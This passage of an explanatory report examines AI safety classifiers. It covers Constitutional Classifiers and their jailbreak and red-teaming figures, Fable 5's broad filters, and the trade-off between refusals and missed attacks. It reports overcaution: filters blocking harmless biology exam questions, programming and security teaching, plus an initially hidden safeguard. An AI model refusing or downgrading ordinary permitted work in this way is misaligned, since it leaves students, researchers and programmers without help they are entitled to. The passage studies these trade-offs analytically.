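A developer can also leave the model unchanged and add a separate classifier to block dangerous exchanges. Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on synthetic conversations generated from written rules about what to allow. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. That version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, which Anthropic described as not statistically significant, and increased computing costs by 23.7%.

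If 100 prompts in a million were such attacks, the first version would prevent about 82 successful attacks with 3,800 refusals, or 47 refusals per attack prevented. That ratio is hundreds of times lower than for the fine-tuning above. But the filter covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and attacks on these subjects are presumably much rarer than attacks in general, so the comparison makes the filter look better than it should.

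*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor. A classifier that needs very little compute checks the model's internal activations during every conversation. It passes suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a stronger classifier instead of refusing them. The first classifier can therefore raise many false alarms without users noticing. The table compares the system with earlier designs. "Flaws" is the number of serious weaknesses that red-teamers found per million attempts.

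| Design | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Flaws per million attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, rebuilt | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, using activations | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final design is better than the older system in every column, so it removed part of the trade-off. It still refuses more than the two designs before it, in exchange for fewer flaws, though the reduction in flaws is uncertain because the 5.1 figure comes from a single flaw. Anthropic describes the drop in refusals as 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older system had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, which would make the drop about a third.

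### Complaints in 2026

Refusal rates rose once the filters had to cover more subjects. SC Media reported more than 30 complaints in April 2026 about Claude Opus 4.7's filter from people doing ordinary programming, structural biology and security teaching. Anthropic warns on a support page that even the identifiers programmers use for versions of their code can set off a filter, because they look like encoded text.

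Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, had much broader filters, which passed flagged requests on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Artificial Analysis, which tests models, saw it on roughly 8% of its tasks, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

Such averages don't show how refusals vary by subject. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small outside test, tried 120 harmless exam questions on the model. The filter blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, and 11 of 15 in virology, but none of the 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. The test ran in a programming tool where a blocked question produced an error instead of an answer from the weaker model.

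Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology questions so that it could release the model for other uses without waiting weeks or months for a better filter, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026). The filter blocked a wide "safety margin" of requests that were very likely harmless. After Anthropic rewrote the rules and retrained the filter, the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%.

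Filters can also be hard to notice. Fable 5 launched with hidden safeguards against some requests about developing AI models. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and make fewer mistakes. This meant fewer refusals, but users could not tell when a safeguard affected them. After researchers protested, the company made the safeguards visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". It also warned of more false positives while it refined them.

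### When a filter only moves the trade-off

A filter gives each exchange a score and blocks those above a threshold. Raising the threshold lets through more harmless requests and more harmful ones. Anthropic likewise describes the safety margin as an adjustable setting, which it made wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Changing the threshold moves the filter along a trade-off curve, as Seo and Han's rescaling does for an image classifier.

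A better filter blocks fewer harmless requests without letting more harmful ones through. Checking whether a change achieved this requires knowing how many harmful requests got through before and after it. For the August update, Anthropic published the drop in blocked requests but not the number of misses. It said that the new filter still generally caught harmful and dual-use research, meaning research that could serve good or harmful ends. Much of the improvement was almost certainly real, because the old filter had blocked material about giraffes and natural selection, which a filter doesn't need to block to catch weapons research.

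Keeping the filter separate also limits the damage to certain subjects. Gupta and colleagues' fine-tuning made their models refuse ordinary requests of all kinds, while Fable 5's filter did not affect mathematics. Sending flagged requests to a weaker model also makes each mistake less harmful, though it doesn't make mistakes less frequent.

None of this helps when a harmless request and a harmful one have the same wording. A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack may both ask how to grow a particular pathogen, and a filter based only on the text has to treat them alike. After the August update, Fable 5 still sent questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, so it remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

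The model lacks information about who is asking. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes verification programmes through which life scientists and security teams can now apply for fuller access. For people who pass, this removes much of the conflict, just as a clue to the group did in the two-group example. But a student or independent researcher without an institution to vouch for them may ask the same harmless question and still get the weaker model.
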